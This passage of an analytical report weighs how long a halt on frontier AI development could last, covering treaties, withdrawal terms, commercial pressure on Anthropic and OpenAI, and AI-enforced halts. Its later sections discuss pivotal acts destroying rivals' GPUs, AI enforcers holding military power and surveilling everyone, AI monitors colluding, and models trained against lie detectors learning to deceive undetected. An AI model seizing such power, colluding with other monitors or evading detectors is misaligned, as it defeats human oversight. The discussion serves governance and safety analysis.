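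This is weak evidence. The member didn't say how many games the team had played, how often the regime survived or what usually broke it. Players go through years of events in an afternoon and may find a quiet decade of compliance dull. They also don't have to face voters, generals or investors. On the other hand, people who join an AI war game probably worry about superintelligence more than the average politician does, so they should be more willing to keep a halt. If the halt still often collapses when they play, that is a bad sign for a real one, though these biases may roughly cancel out.

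The games may have influenced the team's estimates, so their results shouldn't count as independent confirmation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another member of the team, repeats the team's roughly even odds of a breakdown within ten years. The author puts the chance that a covert programme overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the governments to act, at about 20%, and thinks people underrate the danger of breakdown.

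### Laws and treaties

A government that wants its successors to keep a halt can make ending it slow, public and difficult. Friedman, who criticised Plan A for relying too much on inspection, recommends domestic legislation that can survive a change of leadership, along with withdrawal periods and limited first steps that governments can reverse.

A statute is much harder to undo than an executive order. A president who wants to repeal a statute needs majorities in both houses of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from trading in securities, lasted 66 years. But regulators had begun to let banks get around its restrictions long before Congress repealed its main provisions in 1999. A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and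 the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. A president could let an AI halt lapse in the same way, by telling inspectors not to enforce it while the law remained unchanged.

A treaty would make the halt an obligation to other countries as well. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future formats of nuclear arms control* calls legally binding treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively difficult to leave. It points out that even the ABM Treaty, which the United States eventually left, guided American missile defence for more than two decades. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, but in practice a president can leave one without a Senate vote, as Bush did with the ABM Treaty and Trump did with the INF Treaty. In 2023, Congress prohibited presidents from leaving NATO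 without its approval or that of two-thirds of the Senate. It could write the same rule into a law on an AI halt, though the courts might not uphold it.

It also matters whether a successor has to act to end the halt or to keep it. New START ended because two governments failed to agree on anything in time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so a government that wants to leave must now say so. A halt without an end date would also continue unless a successor acted to end it, but governments might refuse to sign one because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

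### Terms for leaving

The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, and New START required three. MIRI's draft would require twelve. The longer period would give domestic opponents of withdrawal time to organise, and a new president may reconsider or lose an election before it ends. A government that has already decided to race could also use the year to prepare in secret, as the Soviet Union prepared its nuclear tests during the moratorium.

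The draft would also let the other members stop a departing state from pursuing superintelligence. That threat is serious for a middle-sized country, but if the United States left, only China could carry it out, and doing so would risk nuclear war. The clause would therefore be weakest against future US governments, the successors who matter most to the halt.

The United States and China could also weaken the halt without leaving it. Scher and colleagues put the agreement under an Executive Council that at first has only those two members, so that it can change the rules quickly. The council could lower the compute cap when algorithms improve, but two later governments could also agree to raise it. Requiring the consent of many more countries to loosen the rules, but not to tighten them, would better protect the halt. However, Washington and Beijing might not accept that requirement, and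 it would make the halt harder to end once alignment was solved.

Plan A tries to reduce what a country would gain by leaving the deal. It would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy its own before its rival seized them. A president who ended the deal would lose the computing capacity built under it. This can deter a successor only if the owners believe somebody would destroy the chips, which by then might be worth trillions of dollars.

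### Independent bodies and shared benefits

Governments sometimes hand a policy to officials whom later governments can't easily dismiss, as they do with central banks. An independent AI inspectorate could publish violations even when the president preferred to ignore them. But it would stay independent only if politicians let it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. An international agency is harder for one country to take over, but the United States left the Iran nuclear deal even though the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran was complying.

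People who benefit from a halt may defend it better than officials can. In *Introducing Plan A*, other countries accept the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. American citizens receive a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and grows very quickly. A politician who wanted to end the deal would have to explain to voters why they should risk that income.

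Most of this wealth comes from AI that keeps improving under the deal, so a strict halt would leave much less to hand out. People could still use existing systems, but they could do that without a halt too. Advocates would mostly have to rely on a benefit that nobody can see, the avoided catastrophe. A leader that imposed the halt alone could pay other countries to comply, but each new legislature would have to approve the money, and foreign payments are easy to cut.

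## Would commercial pressure inside the leader end it?

A leader also has to keep people in its own country willing to accept the losses from a halt. Its AI companies bought chips, hired researchers and sold shares expecting better models, so their owners and staff would have a reason to press for an end to the halt as long as it lasted. If the leader is itself a company, some of these people decide whether the halt continues.

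Anthropic's finances, which it had to publish before its initial public offering in November 2026, show how large the pressure could be. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice and booked $2 billion for matching its employees' donations. It had also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure.

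### What a halt takes from a developer

The largest loss would be the products the company never gets to build. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The opening price of $111.50 valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price soon settled around $97, and *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) gives a value of just over $1.3 trillion, probably from a narrower count of shares. These valuations are about 20 to 30 times annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth.

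If a halt froze Anthropic's revenue at $68 billion a year and the company kept a quarter of it as profit, it would earn $17 billion a year. At 15 times profit, a normal price for a company that isn't growing, Anthropic would be worth about $255 billion, at least 80% less than on its first day of trading. Employees who hold much of their wealth in its shares would lose as heavily as the investors. If Anthropic halted alone, they could also leave for a rival that was still training new models.

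Chips lose value while they stand idle. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, it improves 2.25-fold in two years, so a chip left unused for that time loses more than half its value. The loss would be smaller under MIRI's draft treaty, which also restricts work on better chips. Anthropic relies heavily on rented capacity, so idle capacity would cost it mostly rent. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

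Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

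A leader that halted new training would still earn revenue from its existing models and would have a lot of computing capacity to spare. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, while its total spending on compute and infrastructure was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Most of the difference presumably went to research, and the company could sell some of the capacity used for research to customers instead.

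A halt that also limited the use of existing models would cut the leader's revenue while leaving it with bills to pay. Governments might want such limits if those models could automate AI research. They would find it hard to make the limits narrow, because writing software is a large part of AI research and also one of the main things businesses pay to use Anthropic's models for.

### How long frozen models could pay the bills

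Anthropic's compute commitments had risen to $900.9 billion by 10 November, when it published a payment schedule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that.

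This estimate assumes that a halt on training began in October 2026 and that revenue stayed at $68 billion a year. It also assumes that salaries and other costs besides compute were $18 billion a year, slightly more than in the first half of 2026, which leaves $50 billion a year for the commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion in hand before the IPO. Adding the full IPO proceeds would bring that to about $212 billion, but some of the money went to existing shareholders and bank fees, so the estimate uses $200 billion. It leaves out taxes, interest and new borrowing.

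In the first year the company is $21 billion short. After that it is $67 billion short each year, and its savings run out after 3.7 years, in mid-2030. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of revenue.

| Revenue after the halt begins | Savings last |
|---|---|
| Doubles to $135 billion a year by October 2027 | Indefinitely |
| Stays at $68 billion | 3.7 years |
| Stays at $68 billion for a year, then falls by a fifth each year | 3.1 years |
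| Halves at once because the halt limits use | 2.4 years |
| Stops completely | 1.8 years |

In the second case, the company could almost meet its payments. By the end of 2030 it would be about $39 billion short, less than 9% of what it owed by then, and about 14% more revenue would have closed the gap. After that, the payments fall to a level that revenue from the frozen models could easily cover. Revenue might well rise by 14% without new models, since many businesses are still learning to use the existing ones. Anthropic reports that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, though much of that growth must have come from better models.

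Suppliers would also have reasons to renegotiate. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders, and they would lose more from its bankruptcy than from a delayed payment. But if rivals reached the same capability, they would force prices down, and the third case in the table would be more realistic than the second.

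In this example, a halt that began six months later might be affordable from the start, because Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone and would double in less than six months at that pace. That would not hold if the company used the extra revenue to justify more commitments, as it has done so far. A strict halt on training seems unlikely to bankrupt a leading developer within two or three years, but shareholders would feel the loss on the first day and would start pressing to end the halt long before the money ran out.

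### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warns investors that it may put safety ahead of their returns. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Some investors may pay less for the shares because of this, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

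One such choice has already hurt Anthropic's business. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

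The business plan in the same filing depends on continued development. Mowshowitz reads its core as "closing the loop", in which AI takes over more and more of the work of building better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, but a halt would forbid that work. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does.

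On 30 November, eleven days after its IPO, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This was investors' first chance to react to restraint, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

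This is encouraging but is only weak evidence about a halt on development. A company that withholds a model can still train it, use it internally and sell it later, as Anthropic did with the hacking skills of Mythos. Investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the next model was very good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

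### Who could overrule the managers?

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders who dislike a policy can replace the directors. Etsy, an online marketplace that had promised to serve more than its shareholders, came under pressure from activist investors in 2017. Within a year, its board replaced the chief executive, cut jobs and gave up the company's certification as a socially responsible business.

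Outside investors would find it much harder to end a halt at Anthropic. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and dismiss a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a fall in the share price would cost them nothing. If the founders and the trustees both wanted a halt, other shareholders could sell their shares or complain but couldn't vote the halt down.

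The arrangement protects less well against the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that they can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and both groups own a lot of stock. He also thinks the trustees seem to have been chosen more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the power to pause a release would hold if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Nobody can know that yet, because Anthropic has never had to choose between a long pause and its survival.

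The public-benefit duty wouldn't settle the matter either. It lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and Delaware law gives them wide discretion to balance the two. That discretion would also protect directors who ended a halt because they thought humanity would benefit more if a responsible company stayed ahead. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, and they are the least likely to sue for a longer halt.

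OpenAI gives a nonprofit more formal power. When it reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California required directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, and a safety committee of the foundation can block a release. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation would also lose money in a halt, which would destroy much of the value of its shares, worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation.

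The best evidence on whether such formal powers work comes from OpenAI's earlier structure. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no seat on it. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Besides being loyal to Altman, they had a financial reason to want him back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

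The directors had not tried to impose a halt, and they explained so little that even sympathetic employees had no clear cause to support. A board that announced a specific danger might keep more of its staff. Still, the directors lost to people who had no formal vote, because the company was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft was ready to hire them all. The threat to leave would have been weaker under a halt that also bound Microsoft, because Microsoft couldn't have offered the researchers further work on frontier models.

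### What the companies have promised

The leading developers' written policies mostly make restraint depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had no such condition, but the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy has one. The policy still sets thresholds for extra precautions, including one for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 2 November Anthropic warned investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. Eight days later it told them it had met it, based on what it expected from future models, but it kept developing new models.

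OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is stricter in one respect, because it requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches what OpenAI calls a critical level of capability, until it has worked out adequate safeguards. But another clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework likewise warns that the company may follow its own protocols only if others adopt similar ones.

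Conditions like these would help a universal halt begin, because each company could stop once it knew the others were stopping. They would also make the halt fragile. If one developer broke it, the policies would give every other developer a reason to resume, and none would need approval from a government or court.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. The charter lets OpenAI decide when a rival qualifies, and OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic.

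### When the leader is a state

A government doesn't go bankrupt when an AI company stops growing, but those who lose money will complain to it. The AI company might not pay what it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as their customer, and chipmakers would lose orders. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a campaign group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Such pressure can work. In May 2026 Trump dropped his planned order on new models after objections from Silicon Valley.

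The industry sometimes loses political fights, and its companies don't always agree with each other. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though many technology companies had wanted the ban. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Voters can also oppose the industry. Tangermann notes that politicians who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress.

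A falling stock market can make a government reverse a policy faster than lobbying can. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced high tariffs on most of America's trading partners. American shares fell by more than 10% in two days, the government's borrowing costs rose, and on 9 April he suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. A sudden halt on AI could easily cause a larger fall, because seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the main American share index by value at the end of 2025. Many Americans own shares in these companies through their pensions, and a president might face a market crash before inspections of data centres had begun.

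Lost tax revenue would take longer to hurt. California depends heavily on income tax from the gains of wealthy investors and technology workers. After internet stocks collapsed in 2000, its revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by about two-thirds in a year. The federal government has a broader tax base and can borrow, so it could bear a similar loss more easily.

Chinese leaders don't need campaign donations and can ignore investors for longer than elected leaders can. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and then restricted much of the technology industry. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in value, yet the crackdown continued for about two years. The government eased it as economic growth slowed, so commercial costs seem to have mattered eventually even in China.

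### When every competitor has to stop

Much of the commercial pressure to end a halt comes from the fear of losing ground, and a halt that binds every competitor removes that fear. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 40% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure that wasn't serving customers. It couldn't safely stop this spending while its rivals continued theirs, but if they all stopped together, each could eventually keep much of that money. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated slowing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He proposes a slower pace rather than a halt, and Anthropic promised to take only one of his three steps alone, which is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees.

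Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower race, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Trent is suspicious of this agreement and thinks slowing the frontier would protect the leading companies from competition. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made that call. Trent and Karpf both mean this as criticism, but companies that profit from a halt will also lobby to keep it, so their self-interest could make it last longer.

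American cigarette companies once had a similar interest. In 1969 they offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in this way. Congress instead banned the advertising from January 1971. The companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell by almost a third that year, and no company lost ground, because the ban applied to its rivals too. By 1975, however, they were spending more than before the ban, mostly in places it didn't cover. AI companies under a cap on training would likewise compete through whatever the rules still allowed, such as better data or longer reasoning by existing models, and some of that competition would weaken the halt.

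Incumbents' profits also depend on what the halt restricts. If it lets followers catch up with the frozen frontier, customers would soon pay little more than the cost of running an equally good open model. A low compute cap would protect incumbents much better, so leading developers would have the most reason to defend the rule that followers would most resent. Chipmakers and cloud companies would lose under either rule.

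Even good profits wouldn't satisfy people who bought shares for growth. Suppose a universal halt let Anthropic keep half of its $68 billion revenue as profit. At 15 times profit, it would be worth $510 billion, less than 40% of the lower estimate of its value after the IPO. Its owners would much prefer this halt to one that bound only Anthropic, but they would rather have no halt at all unless they believed that continuing AI development might kill them.

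Commercial opposition to the halt should weaken with time. Once the share price has fallen, new investors buy at the lower price and lose nothing if the halt continues. The heaviest spending commitments run out by 2031, and companies make fewer new ones. Commercial pressure is therefore probably most likely to end the halt in its first few years, although whoever owns the shares would always stand to gain a lot from ending it.

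A leader that imposes a halt on others and keeps the best model for itself would earn monopoly profits for as long as the halt lasted. Its managers and shareholders would have little reason to end the halt early, and might be slow to admit that the danger had passed.

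## Would AI enforcement make a halt last longer?

Several writers have imagined an AI system enforcing a halt. If it worked as its makers intended, it would not lose interest in the halt as presidents, voters and shareholders can. Such a system might last far longer than any government, but the leading AI actor would first have to build it and then trust it.

### Three proposals

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought that a group with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, which amounts to an imposed halt. He wrote that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology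 might be "perpetually stable".

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes a temporary "AI Nanny" that would watch the world through surveillance systems, control a huge force of robots and block any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. Goertzel thought ordinary regulation would fail because small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less and less money and skill. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay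 the Singularity*, considers a version that would permanently hold back AI that could make itself vastly more intelligent.

Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman", but he also puts it roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. That would make it a superintelligence, so the leader would have to build what the halt is meant to prevent.

Yudkowsky's version is the pivotal act. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines this in its entry *Pivotal act* as an action that will still make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only for a while. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that uses microscopic machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have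 to be to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, not as a recommendation.

### How AI could outlast human institutions

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most careful argument that AI could enforce a rule for a very long time. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that once AGI exists, an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is quite similar to a halt on AI.

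Such an institution would first have to preserve its goal exactly. Computers can do this by storing many copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, most of the copies will be corrupted in about one in 3,000 cases with three copies, and about one in three million with seven. Storing the copies on different continents would also protect the goal from any local disaster. None of this requires AI beyond what exists today.

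However, a stored text doesn't settle new cases, such as whether an unfamiliar training method falls under the ban. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole artificial mind that understands the purpose of the rule. For each hard case, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. Existing models could already attempt this, and most proposed halts would let people keep using them. But if the original misunderstood the ban, every copy would misunderstand it in the same way, so a vote among copies wouldn't reveal the mistake.

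The institution would also have to stop depending on people, who die, retire and change sides. Finnveden and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter. The economist Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would probably make more difference than keeping a leader alive, because governments usually fall when such people join a coup or refuse to stop one. Replacing them all would require AI that could do all their jobs. A strict halt would forbid that AI, while Plan A would permit it from about 2035.

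AI systems might also change their goals as they learn. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a state that passed thorough tests, having several copies judge important decisions, and letting copies with less information about a problem supervise those with more. A very cautious institution could stop all technological and philosophical progress so that its systems never faced new questions. An AI enforcing a halt couldn't go that far, because it would have to study new ways of building AI to recognise them.

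Finally, the institution would watch anyone who might threaten it. In the most extreme version, one AI would watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that eight Nvidia A100 chips perform at least roughly as many operations per second as a human brain. Renting all eight cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. Together they have about the capacity of two and a half H100s. The table applies these figures to the groups that a research ban might have to cover.

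| People watched | Cost per year at 2022 prices | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 frontier AI researchers | $4.4 billion | 125,000 |
| 30 million software engineers and chip workers | $2.6 trillion | 75 million |
| 8 billion people | $700 trillion | 20 billion |

A rich government could afford to watch the first group. Watching everybody would cost several times the world's yearly income and take far more chips than exist now, but enough chips could be available under Plan A. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, the United States alone may have up to five billion H100-equivalents in 2032. About a sixth of them could watch every American. A halt that freezes the supply of chips would therefore be safer from this kind of surveillance than one that lets the supply grow. The calculation assumes AI that understands what it sees as well as a human guard does. An AI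 that only read researchers' code and messages would need much less skill and far fewer chips.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to set it up. A leader a few months ahead of its nearest rival has neither, so their argument applies much better to a joint halt than to an imposed one. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they are less sure about aligning the AI and keeping its goals fixed than about storing the goals or defending the institution.

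### Too weak or too dangerous

If the leader's AI is no better than its rivals', the leader can't count on overpowering them, and its margin might last only months or a few years during a halt. A much stronger AI might hold rivals off for decades, but its makers would have to trust it with more power than any government has ever had. Most supporters of a halt want one because nobody knows how to build an AI that deserves such trust.

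Yudkowsky thinks a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everyone else from developing AI. If a harmless system could do it, he thinks, people could probably do it already without AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a similar objection to Goertzel's proposal. As *Nanny AI* summarises it, programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.

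Goertzel disputed the fear that a Nanny would become power-hungry. He argued that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals would have no reason to abandon them. He assumed that programmers would write those goals explicitly, and conceded that control might be harder if developers copied the brain's architecture without understanding how the resulting system worked. Today's models are closer to that case, because developers train them and cannot read their goals from the weights.

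A better reply, from Finnveden and colleagues, is that an enforcer needs only about human-level ability, so its makers could avoid the hardest part of alignment, which is aligning systems much smarter than themselves. If the institution had no competitors, they could also use slow and expensive methods, such as spending years studying how one model thinks. The system would be good enough if it stopped every serious violation and rarely interfered with anyone else, even if it didn't share its makers' values exactly and handled some odd cases badly.

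This reply is convincing, but the makers would get those quiet years only if something else were already enforcing the halt. AI could take over enforcement later, as it does in Plan A. In Scott Alexander's account in *Introducing Plan A*, governments spend the 2030s studying AI that matches top human experts, inside guarded data centres. Once they are very certain that it is aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders still decide ordinary policy. Alexander would then let the AI delay superintelligence until 2100 if it needed that long to be sure of the next step.

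AI enforcement can prolong a halt only if the halt lasts until that enforcement begins. Suppose a halt has a 50% chance of lasting ten years, roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate. Even if perfect AI enforcement began immediately after those ten years, the halt would have at most a 50% chance of lasting 30 years. Suppose instead that trustworthy AI enforcement began then in only half of the surviving cases, cutting the hazard rate to 0.5% a year, while the rate stayed at 7% in the others. The chance of lasting 30 years would then be about 29%, more than twice the 12.5% chance at a constant 7%.

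A full shutdown is harder to time. The reviewer of Plan A expects that slowing AI research tenfold would take massive, intrusive surveillance aided by AI, and that better AI would make a ban easier to enforce. Governments would therefore have to halt development after AI became good enough to police the ban but before it became too dangerous. The reviewer thinks this window is probably not very long and would be hard to hit.

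An AI that blocked every outside rival might still buy little time if people controlled it. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg imagines an enforcer that will allow superintelligence only after a two-thirds vote. A large enough majority favours one design, but people with other values grow more numerous each year, so the majority votes to go ahead while it still can. If its support started at 72% and fell by half a percentage point a year, it would drop below two-thirds in less than eleven years. The majority might therefore launch a design with a serious undiscovered flaw, even though no outside competitor had forced it to hurry.

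### Tools that need less trust

AI could also help sustain a halt without governing anyone. Yudkowsky's argument about weak systems applies to a small group that must stop the whole world by itself. Governments that agree on a halt already have police, inspectors and armies. They mostly lack information about each other, which an AI could supply without being powerful enough to defeat anyone.

Plan A relies on such tools from the start. Inspectors would install devices in data centres to check what the chips were doing. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years, and 80,000 Hours reports that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a national AI project set up a separate team to develop such technology, including controls built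 into the chips. The work is mostly engineering, so a halt at today's level of AI wouldn't prevent it.

In Plan A, AI systems from different companies and countries also monitor each other and report suspicious activity to people. This should work better than a single monitor unless the systems share a fault or learn to cooperate. Many might do one or the other, since developers train most models in similar ways.

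Plan A's most ambitious tool is a reliable lie detector for people. In the scenario, it makes agreements more stable than ever because anyone planning to cheat needs an excuse for refusing the test, and reliable lie detectors for AI follow in 2037. The reviewer puts the chance that lie detection becomes reliable in time at about 70%, close to one Plan A author's estimate. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant said that lie detectors for humans are the only technically hard part of the plan's work on public knowledge, apart from parts that are really alignment problems.

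A lie detector would have to be extremely accurate for governments to act on its results. Suppose inspectors question 20 senior officials, five of whom know about a secret programme, and the test catches 90% of lies. The chance that all five pass is one in 100,000. But if the test also wrongly accuses 5% of honest people, and the country has no programme, there is a 64% chance that at least one of its 20 officials fails. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% to bring that down to 2%. A government could also evade the test by sending only officials who didn't know about the programme.

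AI lie detectors for people were nowhere near that accurate when MIT Technology Review examined them around 2020. It found little evidence that their results could be trusted, and judged the psychology behind them even weaker than the research behind the polygraph. Better AI and brain scanners might make lie detection more accurate, but the forecasts for Plan A assume help from AI that a strict halt would forbid.

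Lie detectors for AI have the advantage that researchers can record everything that happens inside a model and repeat a test thousands of times. Their special weakness is that a model trained with a detector can learn to lie in ways the detector misses, instead of learning to be honest. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, examines both outcomes when developers use a detector during training to flag deceptive answers for the people who grade them. An inspectorate would therefore want to keep its best detector away from developers, which would be difficult if the rules also required the inspectorate to show a suspected violator the evidence.

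Researchers might also learn to read a model's goals from its inner workings. Finnveden and colleagues noted in 2022 that a team at OpenAI had come to understand a small part of one neural network in great detail, though it took a lot of work. People couldn't analyze a whole large network at that pace, but many copies of a human-level AI might. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote a lot of resources to the problem could eventually develop AI whose workings it largely understood. A strict halt would forbid the human-level AI that Finnveden and colleagues expect to do the analysis.

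An AI's makers would need tools of that quality before letting it enforce a halt with nobody able to overrule it. Weaker tools could still be useful as one check among several in an inspection system run by people.

Even excellent detection would guard against only some of the ways a halt can end. It would expose more covert programmes and reassure governments that might otherwise cheat because they suspect each other. But it wouldn't have saved the ABM Treaty or the Iran deal, which American presidents left for other reasons. The AI Futures Project thinks an open breakdown of Plan A's deal is considerably more likely than a successful covert programme, so better detection might help more with the less likely of the two.

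AI might help prevent open breakdowns by making promises binding. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI to carry out a compromise and give it enough military power to enforce the terms. A rising country could then reassure a declining one that it wouldn't break the agreement once it was stronger. But this goes well beyond verification, and it again requires trusting a powerful AI. The reviewer expects AI's ability to enforce agreements to be fairly weak when Plan A has to begin and to grow considerably later.

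### Planning to stop everyone else

An AI company that plans to shut down its rivals by force may make the world more dangerous years before it can carry out the plan. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had in mind plans to hack competitors, destroy their chips with tiny robots or threaten them until they stopped. Such a company would have to hire people willing to be hostile to everyone else. Outsiders would stop cooperating with it, and its staff would begin to suspect each other. Once it had a powerful system, the company would be under pressure to use it before others could defend themselves. Competitors who learned of the plan, perhaps from former employees, would fear for their property and even their safety, and would race harder.

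Critch objects to AI developers building and controlling ways to destroy dangerous hardware, though he doesn't object to humanity having them for an emergency. He thinks a company should show its systems' surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then support regulation. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues for a large change that many institutions bring about together, which takes more coordination but carries less extreme risk.

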